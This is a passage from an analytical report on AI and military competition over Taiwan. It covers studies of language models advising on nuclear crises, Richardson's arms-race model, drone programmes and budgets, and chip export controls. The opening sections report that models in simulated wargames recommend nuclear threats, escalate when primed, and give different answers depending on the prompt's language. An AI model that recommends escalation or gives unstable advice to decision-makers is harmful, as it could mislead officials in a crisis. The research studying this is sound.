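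The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent for the United States. China ranked just below Britain. In a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those written for China cited its no-first-use pledge. Some of these differences may be sensible, since governments have different nuclear doctrines. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models were more warlike than officials would be.

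### Taiwan in English and in Mandarin

American and Chinese officers will probably consult different models in different languages. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, measured how the choice of model and language affects answers about seven disputes between the United States and China. They collected 19,712 answers from five Chinese models, five American ones and one European one. A revised version of the study includes models from 2026.

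Models tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which can look like a political opinion. The researchers therefore asked about each claim and its reverse. For Taiwan, they asked whether a formal American commitment to defend the island would do more to preserve than to undermine stability in the Strait, and then whether it would do more to undermine than to preserve it. The two answers are averaged, so a model that agrees equally with both scores zero, while a model with a consistent position scores between −2 (most pro-Chinese) and +2 (most pro-American).

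The American and Chinese models were furthest apart on Taiwan, where the American ones averaged +0.82 and the Chinese ones −0.68. They hardly differed on the role of the dollar. All 11 models gave more pro-Chinese answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points across the seven topics. Asking in Portuguese moved the answers only about a seventh as far, so most of the shift is specific to Mandarin. The researchers suspect that the models' training data causes this shift, but they did not test this.

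The two effects add up. An American analyst asking an American model in English and a Chinese analyst asking a Chinese model in Mandarin would tend to get opposite answers on whether a US promise to Taiwan lowers or raises tension in the Strait. Each might then see the other government's position as insincere. But the Taiwan result is based on a single claim, and armed forces may adapt the models they use.

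Whether a model leans pro-Chinese or pro-American is also a poor guide to how readily it chooses force. In the nuclear benchmark, the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often, but another Chinese model, ERNIE, chose them least. However, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found different patterns of escalation in Chinese and Western models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. It also reports that all eight models tested escalated more when the prompt first primed them to think about coercion.

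### From a game to a real crisis

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games played only by models as wargames, because wargames are meant to study human judgment and these games produce evidence about models. This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict what Xi Jinping or Donald Trump would do, but a weaker one to using them to study what advice a model might give their staffs.

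Simulated crises may exaggerate how readily AI models would escalate a real one. Models learn from published writing on strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept a limited defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, in order to deter attack, and their private doubts are rarely published. Panda and Reddie think this plausibly explains why models escalate. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which reports a game between two nuclear-armed AI players, maintains that nobody yet knows the cause.

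Computers produced similar results long before language models existed. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the US military tried replacing human players with computer models in early wargames, play became more "rational" and nuclear use more frequent. Human players know that nobody will die, but they still bring their own experience and their feelings about killing to the game.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a fictional contest in which only their own side had nuclear weapons. The models received the same history of play, and only the language of the prompt varied. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Results that depend on the language of the prompt are a poor basis for predicting how any model would behave in a war.

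No government has said that it would let a model decide on nuclear use. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China but not Israel or North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. A model can still influence the decision by drafting the options that reach a leader, and inconsistent answers could do harm at this stage. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, and five staff officers each ask it once, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will bring that recommendation to the meeting, perhaps without knowing that the others received different advice. If one officer asks five times and reports all the answers, the leader at least learns that the model's advice is unstable.

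## Drones, autonomous weapons and the question of an arms race

The United States, China and Taiwan are all buying drones for a possible war in the Taiwan Strait, and engineers in all three are enabling these machines to do more without an operator. Officials and journalists often call this an arms race. In an arms race, each government could spend more every year without becoming safer. Even if the label is wrong, using it could do harm by leading governments to hurry.

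### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, rival governments add weapons mainly because the other side does, and faster than they otherwise would. Two countries that expand their forces at the same time may not be racing. For example, one may be replacing old equipment while the other supports its factories. Arms-race stability means that neither side is under pressure to add weapons in response to the other.

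Arms races can begin without hostile intentions. A government that arms only to defend itself may frighten a neighbour that cannot be sure of its motives. The neighbour then buys weapons too, which alarms the first government. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

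This theory only partly fits Taiwan. A short-range drone that can sink a landing ship but cannot reach the mainland looks purely defensive to Taipei and Washington. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it sees the same drone as an obstacle to unification and an encouragement to separatists. Better information about motives would not remove that disagreement.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described arms races with a pair of equations. In the model, a country's stock of arms, x, changes for three reasons. It grows in response to the rival's stock, y, at a rate a. It shrinks at a rate m, because weapons wear out and taxpayers resent the cost. It also grows by a fixed amount g, which stands for grievances and ambitions that would exist even if the rival had no weapons:

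change in x = (a × y) − (m × x) + g

The rival follows the same rule with x and y exchanged. If both countries have the same rates, their stocks each level off at g ÷ (m − a), provided m is larger than a. If m is not larger than a, each side's response to the other outweighs the restraint imposed by cost, and both stocks grow without limit.

| a (response to rival) | m (restraint from cost) | g (grievance) | Stock at which each side settles |
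|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.65 | 0.6 | 1 | never settles |

Raising the grievance term g by half raises the final stock by half, from 10 to 15, and the stock still levels off. Raising a by 10% doubles the original stock to 20, and raising a to 0.65 makes the stock grow without limit. A political shock such as Pelosi's visit mostly raises g. A technology raises a if it makes each of the rival's weapons more threatening and so prompts a larger response. Cheap weapons can also lower m, because a government can buy more of them before taxpayers object.

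It is hard to tell from a few years of budgets whether a competition will settle, because a race that levels off and one that doesn't can look almost the same at first. Suppose the rates are annual and both sides start from nothing. With a at 0.5 and g at 1, each side has a stock of 1.8 after two years and 6.3 after ten, and the stock gradually approaches 10. With a at 0.65 and the same g, each side has 2.1 after two years and 13.0 after ten, and the growth never stops.

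Taiwan also makes the competition three-sided. If Taiwan and the United States each responded to China at a rate of 0.5, and China responded to both at that rate, an m of 0.6 would no longer be enough for the stocks to settle. It would have to be above about 0.71, which is 0.5 times the square root of 2. Taiwan's economy is too small for it to respond on China's scale, so the example exaggerates the effect, but it shows how an ally's purchases can destabilise a balance that two powers would have reached on their own.

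In Richardson's arms race model, governments react to each other mechanically. They do not negotiate, bluff or keep secrets, and a single number represents all of each side's weapons. The model is useful mainly for sorting evidence. Signs of a dangerous race would be each side buying weapons in response to the other's purchases, and those responses growing as the technology improves.

### How much a weapon does by itself

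The word "drone" covers machines with very different degrees of independence:

- **Remotely piloted.** A person flies the aircraft or boat over a radio or satellite link and decides when to fire. The American MQ-1 Predator worked this way.
- **Partly autonomous.** The machine navigates by itself, or follows and hits a target that a person has chosen. The person can often lose contact in the last seconds without spoiling the attack.
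- **Fully autonomous.** Once someone activates it, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for radars and dives into the ones it finds, has done this for decades.

Jamming pushes armed forces towards greater autonomy, because a drone that recognises a ship by itself can finish an attack after an enemy cuts its radio link, while a remotely piloted one cannot. At a sea-drone exhibition in Taipei in October 2026, officials named AI that can navigate and make decisions under jamming as one of three requirements for Taiwan's drone industry, along with foreign partners and supply chains free of China, according to Eurasia Review's *Taiwan To Acquire, Develop Drones To Strengthen Defense, Boost Exports*.

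Outsiders often cannot tell how autonomous a weapon is. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, in 16 countries. Manufacturers and governments are often vague about whether anyone has used these weapons without human oversight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that the phrase "human in the loop" is losing its meaning, as hands-on control is replaced by a person pressing a button with little idea of why the software chose the target. A software update can change how autonomous a drone is without changing its appearance. A cautious rival will assume the worst, which raises *a* in Richardson's model.

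### Hellscape and the successors to Replicator

In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo described an American plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines as soon as a Chinese invasion fleet set out. The drones are meant to delay the fleet for about a month while larger forces arrive. Paparo called the result an "unmanned hellscape", and the concept is now known as "Hellscape".

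In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to China's advantage in mass, meaning its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. This is the clearest case of one side citing the other's forces as a reason to buy drones. By the August 2025 deadline the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems, not thousands, and it moved the work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, aims to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027.

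Few of those small drones could reach the Strait from Guam, so they would have to be on Taiwan, on ships or in southern Japan before the fighting began. Larger drones can be based farther away. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet that can accompany crewed fighters, has a range of 3,000 miles (about 4,800 kilometres) and costs $2 million to $5 million. Moving thousands of short-range drones forward during a crisis would make Taiwan harder to invade but, like dispersing aircraft, could alarm Beijing.

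### China's drones

China has the larger drone industry. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, and many of the motors, batteries and cameras that foreign manufacturers use. The PLA is also buying much larger drones. The Jiu Tian, a jet-powered drone that first flew in December 2025, can carry about six tonnes of weapons or release smaller drones in flight. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, and large uncrewed submarines. China has also converted retired J-6 fighters into drones, which could draw fire from Taiwan's air defences.

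The low price of drones matters most when Taiwan must use expensive interceptors to shoot them down. In October 2025 President Lai Ching-te announced T-Dome, a multilayered air defense system. Small Wars Journal's *The Perfect Swarm* (2026) argues that China's factories could supply enough low-cost drones, perhaps millions, to overwhelm T-Dome and clear a path for Chinese missiles. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so a defender that fires one at every cheap drone will run out of interceptors long before the attacker runs out of drones.

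It is unknown how well Chinese drone swarms would work in combat. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, and parades and filmed tests show that a drone exists and can fly, but not that hundreds of them can cooperate while an enemy jams their signals.

### Taiwan's 40,000 drones

Taiwan's plans are the most detailed because its legislature has fought over them in public. In May 2026 the legislature removed the money for Taiwanese-made drones from the special defence budget. The cabinet then proposed a separate special budget of NT$210 billion (about $6.6 billion), running to the end of 2031. Lin lists what it would have bought, and Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026) gives the number of drones the government now hopes to acquire in 2027.

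| Type | Planned for 2027 | Total in the special budget, to the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal attack drones | more than 40,000 | 208,200 |
| Coastal reconnaissance drones | 600 | 1,446 |
| Small one-way attack boats | 100 | 1,320 |

Taiwan's armed forces have access to only about 5,000 drones, according to Domino Theory's *Taiwan kicks off new round of drone funding fights*. The special budget averages roughly $31,000 per drone, so it would buy larger machines than the toy-sized ones Taiwanese companies mostly sell abroad. Those companies exported more than 140,000 drones in the first quarter of 2026 for about $115 million, or around $800 each.

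The opposition rejected the special budget and passed its own law on 27 August by 60 votes to 50, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56bn spending cap* (2026). The law caps spending at NT$240 billion over six years, more than the cabinet's figure. The main dispute was over control of the money. The cabinet wanted to commit it for the whole period, while the law spreads it at NT$40 billion a year and requires the legislature's approval each year, though the government can ask for more.

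The KMT argues that buying in stages lets the military keep up with a fast-changing technology. Defence Minister Wellington Koo replies that annual budgets cannot create the steady demand companies need before they build production lines, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor. Cathy Fang, an analyst at a government-funded research institute, supports buying in batches but does not think each batch should wait for a budget vote, according to In Focus Taiwan's *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement* (2026). Drone designs in Ukraine can change every three to six weeks, so a year's delay could put Taiwan eight to 17 rounds of improvement behind.

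Both sides also have political motives. Kessler, who studied Taiwan's drone industry for the newsletter ChinaTalk, says the opposition suspects the government of steering contracts to friendly firms and also gains from making it look incompetent. Kessler adds that local politicians of both main parties treat defence factories as a source of jobs and votes.

The cabinet put NT$55.9 billion for the three types in 2027 into a supplementary budget, which the legislature eventually passed without cuts on 20 November 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *追加預算三讀6,076億元一毛未刪 行政院：卓榮泰表達感謝*. The ordinary 2026 budget, passed in August, already contained NT$63.4 billion in drone-related spending, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026). It is unclear whether factories can deliver 40,000 attack drones in a year. Hanacek and Richards, in *The Arsenal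 of Autonomy*, put Taiwan's output at only 8,000 to 10,000 drones a year, against a government goal of 180,000 by 2028. Exports have since grown quickly, reaching about 210,000 in the first seven months of 2026, but a factory that makes $800 drones cannot necessarily make armed ones that resist jamming.

### Chinese parts and the first swarm tests

Taiwan's drone makers still depend on Chinese components, which are cheap and plentiful. Beijing could stop selling them, and a part could contain a hidden weakness. The August law bars companies and individuals from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau from procurement, requires certified parts and sets fines of up to NT$5 million (about $157,000), according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *快訊／藍白版「無人機條例」三讀！預算2400億可調整 禁中港澳參與採購*.

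The ban on Chinese parts has been difficult to enforce. After repeated reports that Taiwanese contractors had used them, Koo promised that inspectors would take delivered drones apart, visit factories, test cybersecurity and demand signed proof of origin (世界新聞網, *國防部559億無人機艇追加預算 立委批「離譜」 顧立雄：來不及編*). On 2 December 2026 the KMT legislator Ma Wen-chun complained that an army project for training drones had the same problem and that the drones then went unused (呂, *無人機訓練預算暴增10倍 藍委質疑不合理*). Ma is a critic of the government's drone spending and wanted to cut the next year's request, but Koo's promises show that the problem is real.

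Excluding Chinese parts raises the price of each drone, which in Richardson's terms raises m for Taiwan. It also gives Beijing a way to slow its opponents' build-up without buying weapons. Kessler thinks Taiwan's best prospect abroad may be to supply parts such as airframes and motors for other countries' drones rather than compete to sell finished ones. Taiwan will probably keep relying on Western companies for the most advanced software, and its small territory and strict rules leave little room for test flights.

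Taiwan's work on drone swarms is at an early stage. The Ocean Affairs Council and National Cheng Kung University have simulated two fleets of ten drones flying at once and plan to move on to flights over the sea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms*. The researchers want the fleets to coordinate and carry out missions without human intervention. The project belongs to the coast guard, which needs help watching Chinese ships, including civilian vessels that have damaged undersea cables. Koo told legislators that the military's attack boats, unlike the coast guard's surveillance craft, are meant to defeat a landing and should be able to attack autonomously.

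### Whether cheap drones favour the defender

Hanacek and Richards make the optimistic case that Taiwan, though it cannot match China's navy, can make the Strait too dangerous to cross. Sea drones would strike troop transports in shallow water, small piloted drones would hit armoured vehicles, and loitering munitions would attack radars. Each machine is expendable, and every day of delay gives American forces more time to arrive. Taiwan's military has adopted a similar plan and set up a coastal combat command to combine drones, mobile missiles and artillery, according to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting.

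The advantage depends heavily on whether drones get through. Suppose 100 drones, costing about $3.1 million in total, attack one landing ship, and each has a 3 percent chance of hitting it. The chance of at least one hit is 95 percent. If Chinese jamming cuts each drone's chance to 0.3 percent, the chance of at least one hit falls to 26 percent. If better onboard software then raises each drone's chance to 1 percent, it rises to 63 percent. The same number of drones can therefore be a strong or a weak defence, depending on a contest between jammers and software that neither side can observe in peacetime.

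Focus Taiwan's *Drones unlikely to offer Taiwan asymmetric edge over China* (2026) reports the main objection to the idea that drones favour Taiwan. Sam Roggeveen, who directs the international security programme at Australia's Lowy Institute, does not expect drones to change the military balance, because China can use them too and is unlikely to lose a drone race. Nor would drones cancel China's advantages over the United States in the Strait, such as its proximity and larger number of bases. 24tv.ua reported a Ukrainian assessment that Ukraine's sea drones surprised the Russian fleet in the Black Sea, whereas China has had years to prepare.

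Others think drones are useful but insufficient. A 2024 report for American policymakers, described in Taipei Times (2024), concluded that drones alone would not win a war over Taiwan but that the United States must not fall behind in them. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026* (2026) recommends combining many cheap strike drones with Taiwan's artillery, because Chinese precision strikes could destroy the expensive guns, and artillery alone would probably not stop armoured units. At the conference where Roggeveen spoke, Yau Hon-min of Taiwan's National Defense University said that Taiwan cannot produce drones more cheaply than China, so it should prepare to repair, replace and improve its systems during a long war.

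Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, assess drones using four indicators from the academic literature: cost, territorial goals, the best use of resources and how forces use a weapon. They conclude that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defence by wearing down an attacker, complicating its supply lines and making the outcome harder to predict. The advantage lasts only if Taiwan buys drones economically, sustains production, changes its doctrine and overcomes Chinese countermeasures.

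On this evidence, drones probably help the defender most against an invasion, because landing ships are large and slow and must approach one of a few beaches. They help less against a blockade, where Chinese ships could stay farther out and China could use its own drones to watch the ports. Thousands of small launchers scattered along Taiwan's coast are hard to destroy in a first strike and cannot easily disarm China, so they reduce the temptation to shoot first in a crisis, but drones that can reach distant airfields increase it. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack five Russian air bases and destroyed or damaged nuclear-capable bombers on the ground. A government that feared a similar attack during a Taiwan crisis would have reason to launch or disperse its aircraft early.

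### Losing a machine instead of a crew

An uncrewed aircraft or boat can be destroyed without killing anyone on board, so its owner may find it easier to let the matter drop. In 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days while the two governments argued over an apology. By contrast, when a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, China returned it within a week.

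In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether military planners respond differently to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, which acted as planners at an American air operations centre. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three read an otherwise identical scenario in which it had a crew of four, all of whom died.

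All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," said one Army officer. Two of the teams that lost a crew wanted to strike Katunian military facilities, and the third wanted to attack any forces that hindered the recovery of the bodies. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were the three that lost a crew.

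The discussions show why the responses differed. Players who lost a drone joked about it and thought losing a machine did not justify a strike that risked escalation, but they worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. Players who lost a crew spoke more angrily, though they too mostly debated how to prevent future attacks and protect America's reputation. In a separate survey, 158 US military officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

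Real incidents have followed a similar pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. But governments sometimes show restraint even when people die. In 1969 North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane, killing 31 Americans. The United States sent a large force to the region but did not strike back.

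The experiment has limits that matter for the Strait. All the players were Americans with military backgrounds, not civilian leaders or Chinese officers, and nobody played the enemy, so the game ended before Katunia could reply. The drone was also unarmed and remotely piloted. An autonomous weapon that killed Chinese sailors by mistake would give Beijing a reason to retaliate, even though its owner had lost no one. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, particularly from countries with few drones. Taiwan, which has about 5,000, may tolerate fewer losses than China before responding more strongly.

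Restraint after losing a drone can also encourage attacks on drones. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more prone to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation. According to *The Remote Revolution*, the Pardee School's account of a talk at Boston University, Lin-Greenberg also describes a moral hazard in which leaders who can act without endangering their own people use force more readily. This produces more confrontations, but generally less intense ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that frequent small clashes between major powers could grow into larger wars.

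Whether drones make a Taiwan crisis safer depends on both the number of incidents and the risk in each. For example, if crewed aircraft have ten encounters in a year, each with a 1 percent chance of serious escalation, the chance of at least one escalation is about 10 percent. If drones cut the risk to 0.3 percent per encounter but governments accept 50 encounters, the chance rises to about 14 percent. With 20 encounters, it would fall to about 6 percent.

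China has already taken risks with drones that it might not have taken with pilots. In January 2026 a Chinese military drone flew through the airspace of Pratas, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, and Beijing called the flight legitimate training. Sending a crewed aircraft would have been a much graver step. On the other hand, no military clash followed when Taiwanese troops shot down a civilian drone that had flown from the Chinese side near Kinmen in September 2022, less than a month after China's drills in response to Pelosi's visit. A crewed aircraft in either incident would have made it harder for both governments to let the matter drop.

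### Whether "arms race" is the right name

One argument against the phrase "arms race" is that AI is a general technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon. Armed forces use it for warehouses and translation as well as for targeting, so there is no stock of "military AI" to put into Richardson's equation. Civilian companies also do much of the development for commercial reasons, although the competition over chips and export controls makes that work harder to separate from state rivalry. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race, but warned that governments could still rush unsafe systems into service for fear of falling behind.

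The timing of purchases around Taiwan gives the argument some support. Taiwan's plan draws more on Ukraine's experience than on any particular Chinese drone, and votes in the legislature have set its pace. Replicator missed its target because of problems in the United States, not because China slowed down. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent each year from 2023 to 2025, which looks more like a long-term plan than a series of reactions to American or Taiwanese programmes.

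But governments do say that they are responding to each other, and their choices of weapons support this even when the numbers do not match. Hicks justified Replicator by pointing to China's mass. Taiwan wants attack drones to counter China's landing ships, and T-Dome to counter its missiles and aircraft. China's cheapest answer to T-Dome would be more drones, and Taiwan would then need cheaper interceptors. Each side is reacting to the other's forces as a whole, so comparing only the number of drones would miss the reaction.

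In Richardson's model, the evidence suggests that each side reacts to the other's arms (a is positive), that grievance (g) is large, and that restraint (m) is strong in Taipei and Washington, where legislatures and procurement offices slow every plan. No public evidence shows that a exceeds m. Greater autonomy could push a above m, because a weapon that reacts faster than a person makes a slower opponent more vulnerable and gives it a reason to automate too. Each improvement in China's jammers also gives Taiwan and the United States another reason to let drones choose their own targets.

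If the 40,000 drones Taiwan is buying arrive in 2027 and the PLA soon afterwards orders more jammers, interceptors and escort drones than it had planned, that would be much better evidence of an arms race than both sides buying drones at the same time.

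## Taiwan's chips and the competition for advanced AI

Armed forces are testing language models and targeting software that run on specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most powerful ones. The United States has tried to keep the best of these chips from China and to move some of their production to Arizona. Analysts disagree about whether these efforts make an attack on Taiwan more or less likely, partly because they disagree about how much leaders expect advanced AI to shift the balance of power.

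### What TSMC makes

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its biggest customer is Nvidia, the American designer of most high-end AI processors, closely followed by Apple, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The industry labels each generation of this process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

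AI chips also need advanced packaging. A processor that trains large models has to fetch data very quickly, so manufacturers place stacks of memory beside it and connect everything inside one package. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, as particularly important for advanced AI processors. A country that has a chip factory but no advanced packaging plant still has to send its wafers abroad for packaging.

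TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Another firm, Counterpoint, put TSMC's share at 75 percent in the third quarter (Lahiri, *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, 2026).

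These shares include simple chips for cars and appliances, so they understate how concentrated the most advanced production is. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (Liu, 2026) cites a 2023 US International Trade Commission estimate that Taiwan has about 21 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity but makes about 92 percent of logic chips (the kind that do calculations) below 10 nanometres. High-performance computing, which includes AI, supplied 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

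### The Arizona factories

TSMC announced a $12 billion project in Phoenix in 2020. It has since increased the plan several times, most recently in July 2026, to $265 billion for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). President Donald Trump attended the ground-breaking for the fifth fab on 4 December 2026. The table draws on TSMC's targets in Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) and on Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

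| Fab | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4-nanometre | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3-nanometre | Building complete, volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2-nanometre and its successor, A16 | Equipment due from September 2027, volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not announced | Site preparation began by July 2026 |
| Fifth | Not announced | Ground broken in December 2026 |

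TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors, and Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. But TSMC keeps its newest processes in Taiwan, where its engineers develop them. Taiwan News reports that Taiwan's government also enforces an "N-2 rule", which limits overseas fabs to technology two generations behind the most advanced in Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, note that chips made in Arizona will have to go to Taiwan for packaging until Arizona has its own packaging plants running. They thought the United States was unlikely to achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Investment has grown since then, but neither the packaging plants nor the third fab is operating yet, so that estimate still looks reasonable.

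Washington has also used trade policy to bring chip production to the United States. Under a January 2026 agreement, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit (Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*). Trump has accused Taiwan of "stealing" the American chip business, a charge Taiwan's government rejects.

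### Export controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The stated purpose was to stop China using them to modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

The US chip export controls of October 2022 came two months after Pelosi's visit to Taipei, but only the timing suggests a connection. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) traces the controls to restrictions from Trump's first term, which ended more than a year before Pelosi planned her trip. China's military drills after the visit may have hardened opinion in Washington that autumn, but this is a guess.

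In October 2023 BIS changed the technical test that decides which chips need a licence, because manufacturers could design chips to get around the old one. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers rerouting shipments. The United States also pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)).

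The United States then loosened other controls. According to Pham and Scholten, it lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025 and began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to China case by case in January 2026. It has charged a fee on some sales instead of blocking them, and it cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200.

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American AI chips rented access to them abroad. After 2022, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule released on 16 November 2026. The rule requires a supplier or data centre anywhere in the world to get a licence before giving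 companies based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

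Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates the rule from 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The legal basis of the US rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that selling computing time was not an export, and it had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over such services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already banned the practice. It also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act, which WilmerHale takes as a sign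 of disagreement inside the government.

### Smuggling and China's response

Some chips reach China illegally. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as its reason for the new country licences, and Malaysia has announced that its data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that the US government had reportedly wanted to blacklist. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later. On 3 December Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. Huang said the company had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek. Nobody has established how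 many chips get through. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think even sophisticated smuggling networks cannot offset the controls.

Beijing has retaliated and is trying to replace what it cannot buy. It restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets, which American manufacturers need, and in 2025 it claimed the right to control their use outside China. Its current five-year plan makes self-sufficiency in advanced chips and AI a matter of strategic independence. Sales at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC grew by 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

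The export controls have still held back China's AI industry. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China had "limited computing power", and the AI company DeepSeek delayed a model because it lacked chips. Pham and Scholten estimate that China has about 15 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and the United States 74 percent, though the Federal Reserve considers these data uncertain. To make the most advanced chips in quantity, China would need its own version of the extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. According to credible assessments, it is unlikely to have a working one before 2030.

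### Whom the silicon shield deters

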